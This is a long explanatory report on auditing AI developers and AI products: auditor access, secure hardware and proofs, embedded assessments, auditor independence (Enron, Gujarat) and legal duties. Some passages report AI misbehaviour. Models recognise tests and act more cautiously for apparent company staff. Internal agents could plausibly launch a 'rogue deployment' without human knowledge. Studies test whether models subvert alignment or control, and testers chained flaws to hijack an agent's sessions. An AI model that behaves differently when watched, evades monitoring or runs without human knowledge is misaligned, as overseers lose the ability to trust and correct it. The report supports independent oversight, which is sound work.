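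Interviews help fill gaps in the records. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, and that they mainly need access to people. Staff may be cautious with an outsider, so it helps to ask several people the same question separately, and to ask for demonstrations instead of descriptions. For example, if an engineer says that nobody can release an untested change, the auditor can ask to watch them try.

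The auditor then has to look for evidence against the emerging conclusion. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also considered evidence from outside the report, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not establish this. An auditor who merges those two judgements will either accept a weak argument because its conclusion is right or reject the conclusion along with the argument.

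Accountants have standard forms for conclusions that are not wholly favourable. If the supplier had followed its procedure except in the emergency releases, the auditor could give a qualified conclusion that names the exception. If breaches were serious and widespread, the conclusion would be adverse. If the supplier had lost half its records, the auditor might have to decline to give a conclusion, leaving open whether the supplier kept its promise.

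### What internal and outside auditors can find

The people who carry out an audit determine much of what it can find, because they differ in what they can see and when.

| | Internal audit | Outside audit without the developer's help | Outside audit with privileged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Staff who did not build the system | Researchers, journalists or customers | A third party with an agreement |
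| What it can find | Skipped tests and undocumented decisions, early enough to change the product | Failures that any user could meet, and false public statements about them | Gaps between policy and practice, and risks from unreleased models |
| What it may miss | Problems that colleagues share or managers would rather leave alone | Causes, internal use and past decisions | Anything the agreement leaves out |

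Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out a procedure for internal audit in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Auditors scope the project, map the people involved, collect documents, test the system, and reflect on whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The procedure runs alongside development, so the company can stop a bad product before releasing it. Its weakness is that the auditors work for the company they are judging, and outsiders may never see the result.

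Outsiders can still produce strong evidence without the company's help. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 people. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. But the outputs could not show what each company had known or tested before selling its program.

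Auditors can answer such questions with privileged access, which they get on terms the developer has accepted. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supplement a company's expertise "where appropriate". Under a voluntary scheme, the developer mostly decides when such assessments are appropriate.

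### Why queries alone are not enough

| Access | What the auditor receives | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The model's answers to inputs the auditor sends | Failures on the inputs tried |
| Partial internals | Also, for example, the probabilities the model gave to other answers | Near misses |
| Full internals | The weights, and permission to retrain a copy | Directed searches for failures, and abilities that training has suppressed |
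| Documents and staff | Training data, code, test results, decision records and interviews | How the developer reached its decisions and what it left untested |

Suppose the hospital's system marks any message that scores above 0.50 as urgent. An auditor who can only query the system sees that it marked 200 urgent messages correctly. An auditor who can also see the scores might notice that all 200 scored between 0.51 and 0.53, so a slight change in wording could have caused the system to miss them.

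*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than the ability to query a model. An auditor who can only send queries learns how the model responds to the inputs they try and has to guess about the rest. With access to the weights, the auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer, and so find failures that trial and error would probably miss. They can also briefly retrain a copy of the model, which can bring back abilities that safety training hid but did not remove. Queries alone also make it hard to distinguish the model's behaviour from the effect of the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from a filter, which would offer no protection if someone stole the weights and ran the model without it.

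The argument is most convincing for claims that something cannot happen. One harmful answer to one query refutes such a claim, whatever access the auditor has. Supporting the claim requires a search that would probably have found the failure if it existed, and full access to the model's internals makes that search much more powerful. The argument is weaker as a reason for demanding full access in every audit. An auditor checking whether two managers signed each release needs the release records and would gain nothing from the model's weights.

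The timing of an auditor's access matters as well as its depth. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues that testing only the final version misses risks that arise while the company is still using the model internally. Training may also hide evidence of risks. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. An auditor needs access to intermediate versions to see such a change happening.

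*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

Privileged access can distort an audit's test results. Krywko describes an August 2026 study by the non-profit research lab Transluce, which gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. An auditor who works through an employee's account may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does, and should repeat some tests from an ordinary account.

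### Developers' reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to limit access. They cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights, and each outside evaluator has a password that could be stolen. Training methods are valuable to competitors. Documents that an outsider holds or has written may also become evidence in court. Charnock and colleagues give the example of the US bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach.

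Other industries manage similar risks. In US patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer at the offices of that side's lawyers and cannot take copies away. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable room with read-only access to a bank's systems. Developers could use the same methods, and could also bar evaluators from joining a competitor for a period afterwards. An evaluator bound by this restriction might pose less risk than an employee who can join a competitor immediately.

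Embarrassment is a weaker reason for secrecy, because an audit that could never embarrass the developer would provide little assurance. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. These might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but readers wouldn't know how many unfavourable reports had been withheld. If every audit had to be announced when it started, readers could at least count how many were never published.

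### Secure rooms, secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Auditors can already work in a secure room on the developer's premises, using the developer's computers. The developer logs what they do, and someone screens their notes before they leave. This protects the weights from theft over the internet, but it depends on the developer showing the auditors the real system. For material too sensitive even for the room, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise or analyse it. The auditors would then need to test that AI system too, for example by giving it documents whose contents they already know.

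Secure hardware could protect the secrets of both the auditor and the developer. Some processors keep data encrypted while they work on it and issue a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the program they are running. An auditor could send private test questions into such a processor, the developer could send in the weights, and only the scores would come out. Chipmakers already sell this technology, including for the chips that run large models, but it is vulnerable to physical tampering. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors through a device attached to the memory. The developer is the party the auditor most needs to check, but it usually has the machines in its own building, so the hardware offers less protection against the developer than against outsiders.

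Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the machine. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to one model and then prove that a given response came from it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Proving every response would therefore take far too much computation, but proving a sample could be practical, because proving 1 response in 1,000 would add only about 7% to 10% to the total.

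### Checking that the audited model is the deployed one

An audit of one model is of little use if the company then runs another. The simplest way to check for this is with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file of model weights and that changes if any number in the file changes. The auditor records the hash during the audit and later compares it with the hash of the file on the company's servers. The auditor still has to trust that the company uses this file to serve customers.

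An auditor without inside access can put a few hundred questions to a model, save the answers, and ask the same questions again later. A large change in the pattern of answers suggests that the company has changed something. The check is cheap and doesn't need the company's cooperation. However, similar answers don't prove that the model is the same, and a company that recognised the questions could send them to the old version.

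A sample of cryptographic proofs would be harder to cheat. The company would first commit to all its responses, and the auditor would then choose at random which ones the company had to prove. If the company had secretly used a cheaper model for 1 response in 100, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those responses. FlashProve is still a prototype, so most auditors have to rely on fingerprints, server logs and repeated questions.

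None of these methods covers the settings, filters and standing instructions around the model, so the auditor should record those too and check them as often as the weights.

### Government testing and Singapore's pilot

Governments got early access to models before most private auditors did. The UK institute now called the AI Security Institute started its evaluation team in November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In 2024, the institute and its US counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

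By 2025, the two institutes were also testing safeguards in more depth. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how US government testers studied its ChatGPT Agent before release and attacked it afterwards. They combined two previously unknown flaws into an attack that could take over a user's session about half the time. The UK testers could examine safeguards that OpenAI had not made public and switch some of them off, and they sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. These results are good evidence that deeper access helps testers find faults, but they don't show how many faults remained, and OpenAI chose which results to describe.

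Singapore tried a different arrangement, for companies that use AI rather than those that build the largest models. In the *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), the government-backed AI Verify Foundation and the country's media and technology regulator paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants found that the risks worth testing depended heavily on how the AI was used, that suitable test data rarely existed in advance, and that testers often had to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. They also found that AI models could grade results, but only with care and human checking. All the organisations volunteered, so the pilot is better evidence of how to test a cooperative company than of what an auditor would find at a reluctant one.

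### Outside reviews of developers' risk reports

Reviewers of a risk report start from the developer's argument and check whether the evidence supports it. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage and assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR also saw non-public material, including the company's internal review of the report, the survey questions and some of the company's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research.

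Reviewers who gather their own evidence can go beyond the developer's argument. In early 2026, METR studied four companies that gave it access to their most capable internal models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. No single company's public risk report could have supported a finding about all four.

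Greater access can also leave readers with less evidence to check. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they must largely trust METR's interpretation, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

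The access did let METR raise a disagreement that outsiders could not have raised. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Embedded assessments

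In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer with access like that of staff. After the break-ins of summer 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host such assessments. That September, Charnock and colleagues argued that the method allows deeper access under tighter security, exposes risks that depend on a company's internal systems, lets evaluators follow up on surprises, and can speed up repairs and investigations.

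The March pilot at Anthropic supports much of this. METR said the flaw in traffic labelling was "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of the company's infrastructure. The evidence on time and money is less encouraging. METR and Redwood Research planned two days at OpenAI and needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to analyse. They delegated much of the work to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000 and were often unreliable. They also couldn't query the model involved.

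The paper sets out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes the terms of an actual agreement in unusual detail, so readers can compare them with the recommendations.

| Question | Charnock and colleagues recommend | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can reach, and model alignment | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
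| How to gather information | Systems, staff and documents, with the access of comparable employees | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
| How long | Continuously | Six weeks |
| When | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | Once, from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
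| On what terms | Access, security, independence and legal protection agreed in advance | No payment; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
| What to publish | A detailed report at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | A report under Transluce's editorial control, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Where to take concerns | A senior employee, then the board or another oversight body | An OpenAI contact, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

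The biggest difference is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Outsiders cannot test these models themselves, and the dangers of internal use were a main reason for embedding evaluators. The committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the complete findings, so someone with authority over OpenAI will see them even though the public won't. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

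OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire alongside Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. METR also has six people at Anthropic, with access to company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls their access "employee-like" and says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

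Critics doubt that OpenAI's programme deserves the same description. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is an obstacle because an employee with a concern about management may not want management to know about the conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

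Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. This would make it easier to judge whether evaluators had enough access. For example, an evaluator checking the claim that monitors cover all internal agents needs to see the traffic, and if the developer refuses to show it, the claim is left unsupported. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare how much each developer lets outsiders see.

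## Choosing an auditor who is competent and independent

An auditor with full access can still fail to recognise a problem or choose not to report it. The 200 hospitals that use the message system reduced the risk of unreported problems by hiring the auditor themselves, whereas in most AI audits the company being audited hires the auditor.

### How auditors come to depend on the companies they audit

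Suppose the supplier pays the auditor £100,000 a year, a third of the auditor's income. Even without a bribe, the auditor has a reason to soften the report, because the supplier could respond to a harsh one by hiring a more lenient auditor next year. The supplier can also keep awkward matters out of the report by setting a narrow scope, such as one that covers the release of new models but not the settings that technicians change by hand.

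Other ties are less visible. If the auditor once advised the supplier on its release procedure, criticising the procedure would mean criticising their own advice. A lead auditor who hopes for a better-paid job at the supplier may also be lenient with future colleagues. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about narrow scopes and auditors who review their own work, and criticises a White House accord that calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them. These warnings are sound even though Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may provide it.

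Many assessors are small, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out, so they can easily become dependent on one AI company's fees. Refusing payment does not entirely remove this dependence. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators need developers' cooperation to see future models and may feel pressure to avoid findings that would endanger that cooperation. Transluce took no payment for its work at OpenAI, but it still needs OpenAI's permission to come back.

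### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, a US energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for several years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron had also hired many of its finance staff from Andersen, including its chief accounting officer. When one of Andersen's experts on accounting rules objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from its work for Enron.

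Staff at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, destroyed Enron documents as the company came under investigation, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the US advocacy group Transparency Coalition, uses the collapse to show how much an auditor has to lose. That risk did not deter Andersen, perhaps because it was sure to collect its fees but might never be caught.

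Bringing in an outside auditor is not enough if the AI company chooses and pays that auditor. Enron and the German payments company Wirecard both had outside auditors who approved false accounts for years. The European think tank interface cites the two companies as reasons not to rely on AI developers' internal tests, but they also support this stronger conclusion.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body supervised by the government. The PCAOB registers the auditors of public companies, sets standards for them, inspects their work and can fine them. The act also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor.

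Inspections by the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board suggest that poor audits are still common. In 46% of the audits its inspectors reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The share among all audits is probably lower, because the board picks riskier audits to inspect. Inspectors also need protection from the people they inspect. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in a case in which its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Former board employees whom KPMG had hired helped them get the lists.

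### The experiment in Gujarat

Enron is one case, so it cannot show how auditors would have behaved under different rules. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how different rules affect auditors, working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. On paper, the rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report.

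Plants chose and paid their auditors, however. They paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), although the work for a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one.

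| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | The regulator, rarely | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings |

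To compare the two systems, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the repeat readings showed that only 41% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

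About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate fall compared with the usual variation between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished offenders. It threatened closure or cut off electricity or water in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was slightly above.

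The evidence on false reports is stronger than the evidence on emissions. Part of the estimated fall in pollution comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The extreme readings were probably real, because the same plants had a history of violations.

The study also could not test each part of the package separately. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no comparison group had everything except the bonus. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor could have kept the money and still invented the readings.

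Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the gross cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that the effects might weaken over time if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. The central fund was money raised for the study, so the experiment doesn't show whether plants would have accepted a levy to pay for it.

### How far the result carries over to AI

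An engineering college could check an auditor's figure by measuring emissions from the same factory chimney a week or two later. Some AI audit results are just as easy to check, such as the number of releases made without two signatures. Other AI audits end in a judgement that a developer's catastrophic risk is "very low", and two honest auditors could disagree about that after reading the same evidence.

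Random repeat checks also work best when auditors do a lot of similar work. An auditor who falsifies ten readings, each with a 20% chance of being repeated, has an 89% chance of facing at least one check (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If inspectors repeated one audit in five, an evaluator who examines two frontier developers a year would have only a 36% chance of facing a check that year. With so few audits, repeating part of every one would be better.

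There are also very few people to assign. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on safety evaluations of frontier AI outside the developers. Many of their organisations specialise, so a random draw could send experts on biological weapons to examine a company's defences against theft. A regulator could restrict the draw to teams with the right skills, but for some subjects that might leave only one team.

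The plants in Gujarat had reason to fear an accurate report because the regulator could shut them down. Miranda Bogen of CDT, who used to lead responsible AI work at Meta, argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe (reported in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). If no one can penalise a developer for a bad result, honest auditing may do little beyond producing better information.

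The experiment is a closer guide for ordinary AI products, which have many suppliers and faults that are easier to measure. Each of the 200 hospitals could put £600 a year into a fund, raising £120,000. An administrator with no stake in the supplier could draw an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, pay it £100,000, and spend the other £20,000 on having a second firm repeat some of its checks without warning. The administrator should also be independent of the hospitals, which might not welcome a bad result because they would have to replace a system their nurses rely on.

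### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it helps to prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests | Readers mistaking a dependent auditor for an independent one | Very little, but the dependence remains |
| Cooling-off periods between jobs | Auditors favouring a past or future employer | Fewer available experts, and possibly pay while they wait |
| Rotation of auditors | Auditors growing too close to a client | Each new auditor has to learn the company's systems |
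| Assignment by a regulator | Companies shopping for a lenient auditor | Staff to run it, and some poor matches of skills to tasks |
| Pooled funding | Auditors fearing the loss of a client's fee | A levy, and someone to set fair fees |
| Insurers as payers | Auditors flattering the company | Higher premiums, and little attention to harms the policy excludes |
| A body that inspects auditors | Careless or dishonest audits | Inspectors' salaries, and more people with access to secrets |

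Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt and a reasonable minimum. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, already requires it in its evaluation standard. But a reader who learns that an auditor earns 40% of its income from one developer still can't tell whether that income affected the report.

A stricter measure would limit the share of an auditor's income that comes from any one client. In other industries, regulators often worry when that share exceeds 10% or 15%. An auditor needs at least ten clients to keep each at or below 10%, and there are barely that many frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

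Cooling-off periods have a similar drawback, because the people who best understand a frontier developer have often just left one. Brundage and colleagues would let recent former employees do narrow technical tasks but not lead the audit. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

The evidence for rotating auditors is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Three former heads of the US financial regulator recommended rotation to Congress after Enron, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with the same plant, and they still filed false reports because each new auditor also wanted to please the plant. Duflo and colleagues say that assignments of more than a year may be better where learning about a client takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing. The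 same is probably true of frontier AI audits.

Assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a common fund deal with the cause more directly, but neither is enough alone. If companies can still choose their auditors, a common fund does not stop auditors from competing to be lenient. If a regulator assigns the auditor but lets the company negotiate the fee, the company can pay too little for proper work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign auditors to audits. Paying the fees would be voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out.

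Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate reports, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer whose policy pays out at most $50 million has no more reason to look for a fault that could cause $5 billion of damage than for one that could cause $50 million. Brundage and colleagues think it is promising for insurers or regulators to pay auditors, but they recommend no particular model because there is little evidence beyond Gujarat. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

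An inspection body is the most expensive addition, but it can find problems that the other remedies don't address, including incompetence in well-meaning auditors. The cost depends on how much of the audit it repeats. Based on Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates, repeating a fifth of an AAL-1 audit might add $60,000 to $120,000. That is a trivial sum for a frontier developer, but it is harder to persuade the developer to let a second team see its secrets.

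### Certifying competence

An auditor who doesn't understand the system is no better than one who isn't independent, but buyers have few ways to tell whether an auditor is competent. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market, employing about 12,500 people, but calls the quality of their work unclear. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but UKAS, the national accreditation service, has not accredited any of the issuers.

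The government considered certifying people, certifying methods and accrediting firms. It chose to start with people, through a consortium that will write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of skills before working towards professional certification or registration. This should help a hospital check that an auditor knows both machine learning and audit procedure. It won't show whether the auditor's employer allowed enough time for the work or rewrote their conclusion.

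Certifying a method, such as a bias audit, would make results from different firms easier to compare. But certification is slow and expensive, which favours large firms. The roadmap cites the Common Criteria for security products, where certification takes six months to a year on average. Certification could also give the false impression that experts agree on a method, and make the method harder to update.

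Accrediting a firm means confirming that it can do assurance work competently, impartially and consistently. Of the three options, only accreditation directly examines the firm, where most threats to independence arise. The government thought the market was too young for accreditation, partly because assurance firms offer such different services. That is a sensible reason to wait before accrediting "AI assurance" as a whole, but accreditation for a narrower service, such as testing medical triage software, might be possible sooner.

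Until such schemes exist, buyers can test an auditor themselves. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying a monitor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. The hospitals could give each candidate a copy of the supplier's release records with 20 planted faults, such as a signature dated before the test it approves. Finding 18 of the 20 would be better evidence of a firm's competence than a certificate, although real faults may be harder to spot than invented ones.

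### California's register and Virginia's study

California has passed two laws that address different parts of the problem. One, summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

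Registered auditors must not have an interest in the audited company that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and must not seek or accept a job there while taking part in the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have banned them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards. Under the final rule, an auditor could finish a favourable report and begin job talks with the company days later, unless the more general rule on conflicts prevents it. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the law's rules on independence and reporting if they meet certain conditions, because their state board already regulates them.

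Registration identifies an auditor, but the summary includes no test of skill. The other law comes closer to one. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must act by 1 January 2028 on how to select and regulate "independent verification organisations", bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Working groups will help it identify standards. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and says it will include requirements for expertise, credible methods and independence.

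An early draft of SB 813 offered developers a much larger reward for certification. If a certified system injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. This presumption, which legislators removed, would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to seek the most lenient certifier.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition, which also advised legislators in Illinois and California, expects a bill in early 2027. Illinois will require yearly audits starting in 2028, so some developers will have to choose an auditor before California's register opens.

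### Private auditors, public inspectors or both

The Frontier Model Forum says developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, given the model, its use, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. A developer knows both when a test would be informative and when it would be embarrassing, and under this arrangement readers can't tell which consideration determined its choice.

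Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public oversight. A non-profit modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board would set standards, accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from those who do poor work. A government would give final approval to the standards. The non-profit could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. To make capture less likely, its board would include many people from outside the AI and audit industries, and several governments could share the power to appoint and remove members. Brundage and colleagues favour this arrangement partly because the non-profit could pay more than a government and adapt faster. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, which could gain business from mandatory audits.

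CDT says the value of third-party assessment depends on its design, and warns that a bad system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. An inspection body might make auditors more honest without preventing any of these failures. For instance, an honest audit of the message system's security would not help patients whom the system ranks too low because they write poor English. The abandoned reward in SB 813 is an example of the last failure, because a certificate could have made it harder for an injured person to win a case.

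CDT also lists proposals, without naming their supporters, for a government body to assess AI systems and approve them before release. Public inspectors would not need a developer's fees, and a law could give them access that private auditors have to negotiate. They may also be easier to recruit than critics suppose. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and is larger than any of the non-profit evaluators that Brundage and colleagues describe.

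But governments can fail as inspectors too. Gujarat's court introduced private audits because people thought government inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits. The Federation of American Scientists wants accredited private auditors to do the testing because, it argues, recent US Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to remain expert and politically independent. A government that hopes to attract AI companies, or to use their models for defence, also has a stake in the outcome of an audit.

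The Gujarat results support combining private auditors with public inspectors. Private firms did the routine audits there, and became much more accurate once someone other than the company being audited chose them, paid them and repeated some of their work. Public inspectors are scarce, so they could have more effect by repeating parts of private audits than by doing every audit themselves. A team of 20 that can fully audit four developers a year could instead repeat a fifth of the work in each of 20 audits, without telling the auditors in advance which fifth.

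## Meeting legal duties and obtaining certificates

The 200 hospitals chose to hire an auditor, but some laws require an outside check. Others let a company check its own work or require it only to publish its plans. Which laws apply depends on the organisation's role, what the system will do and where people will use it.

### Role, use and place

The EU AI Act separates providers, which develop systems and sell them under their own names, from deployers, which use them in their work. The hospital is a deployer and its supplier is a provider. But the hospital could take on a provider's duties if it bought a general-purpose chatbot and set it to sort patients' messages, because that would give the chatbot a high-risk purpose its maker did not intend.

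The legal duties that apply to an AI system usually depend more on its use than on its technology. The same language model could face strict rules when it ranks job applicants and almost none when it drafts a canteen menu. Duties also generally depend on where the system is sold or used, so a company cannot avoid a law by having its headquarters elsewhere. The Illinois law on frontier AI, for example, covers large developers that operate a frontier model even partly in the state.

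| Role and use | Place | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a system for a listed high-risk use, such as hiring or public benefits | EU | Conformity assessment under the AI Act |
| Organisation that uses such a system | EU | Duties to follow the supplier's instructions, keep logs and assign competent people to oversee it |
| Developer of the most capable models | EU, California, New York, Illinois | Safety frameworks, outside evaluation and, in Illinois, an annual audit |
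| Employer that uses software to score applicants | New York City | Annual bias audit |
| Online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | EU | Annual audit under the Digital Services Act |

Other countries are adding their own rules. The law firm Cooley notes that Vietnam requires conformity assessments, audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes.

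### Self-assessment and outside bodies under the EU AI Act

A provider of a high-risk system has to carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The kind of system determines who does the checking. It may be a notified body, which is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.

| Kind of high-risk system | Example | Who checks it | Duties apply from |
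|---|---|---|---|
| Most stand-alone systems | A model that helps decide who receives a benefit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Stand-alone biometric systems | Software that identifies people by their faces | The provider, if it has fully applied the official EU standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Products that already need an outside check under EU safety law | Software that helps to diagnose disease | Usually the notified body that checks the product | 2 August 2028 |

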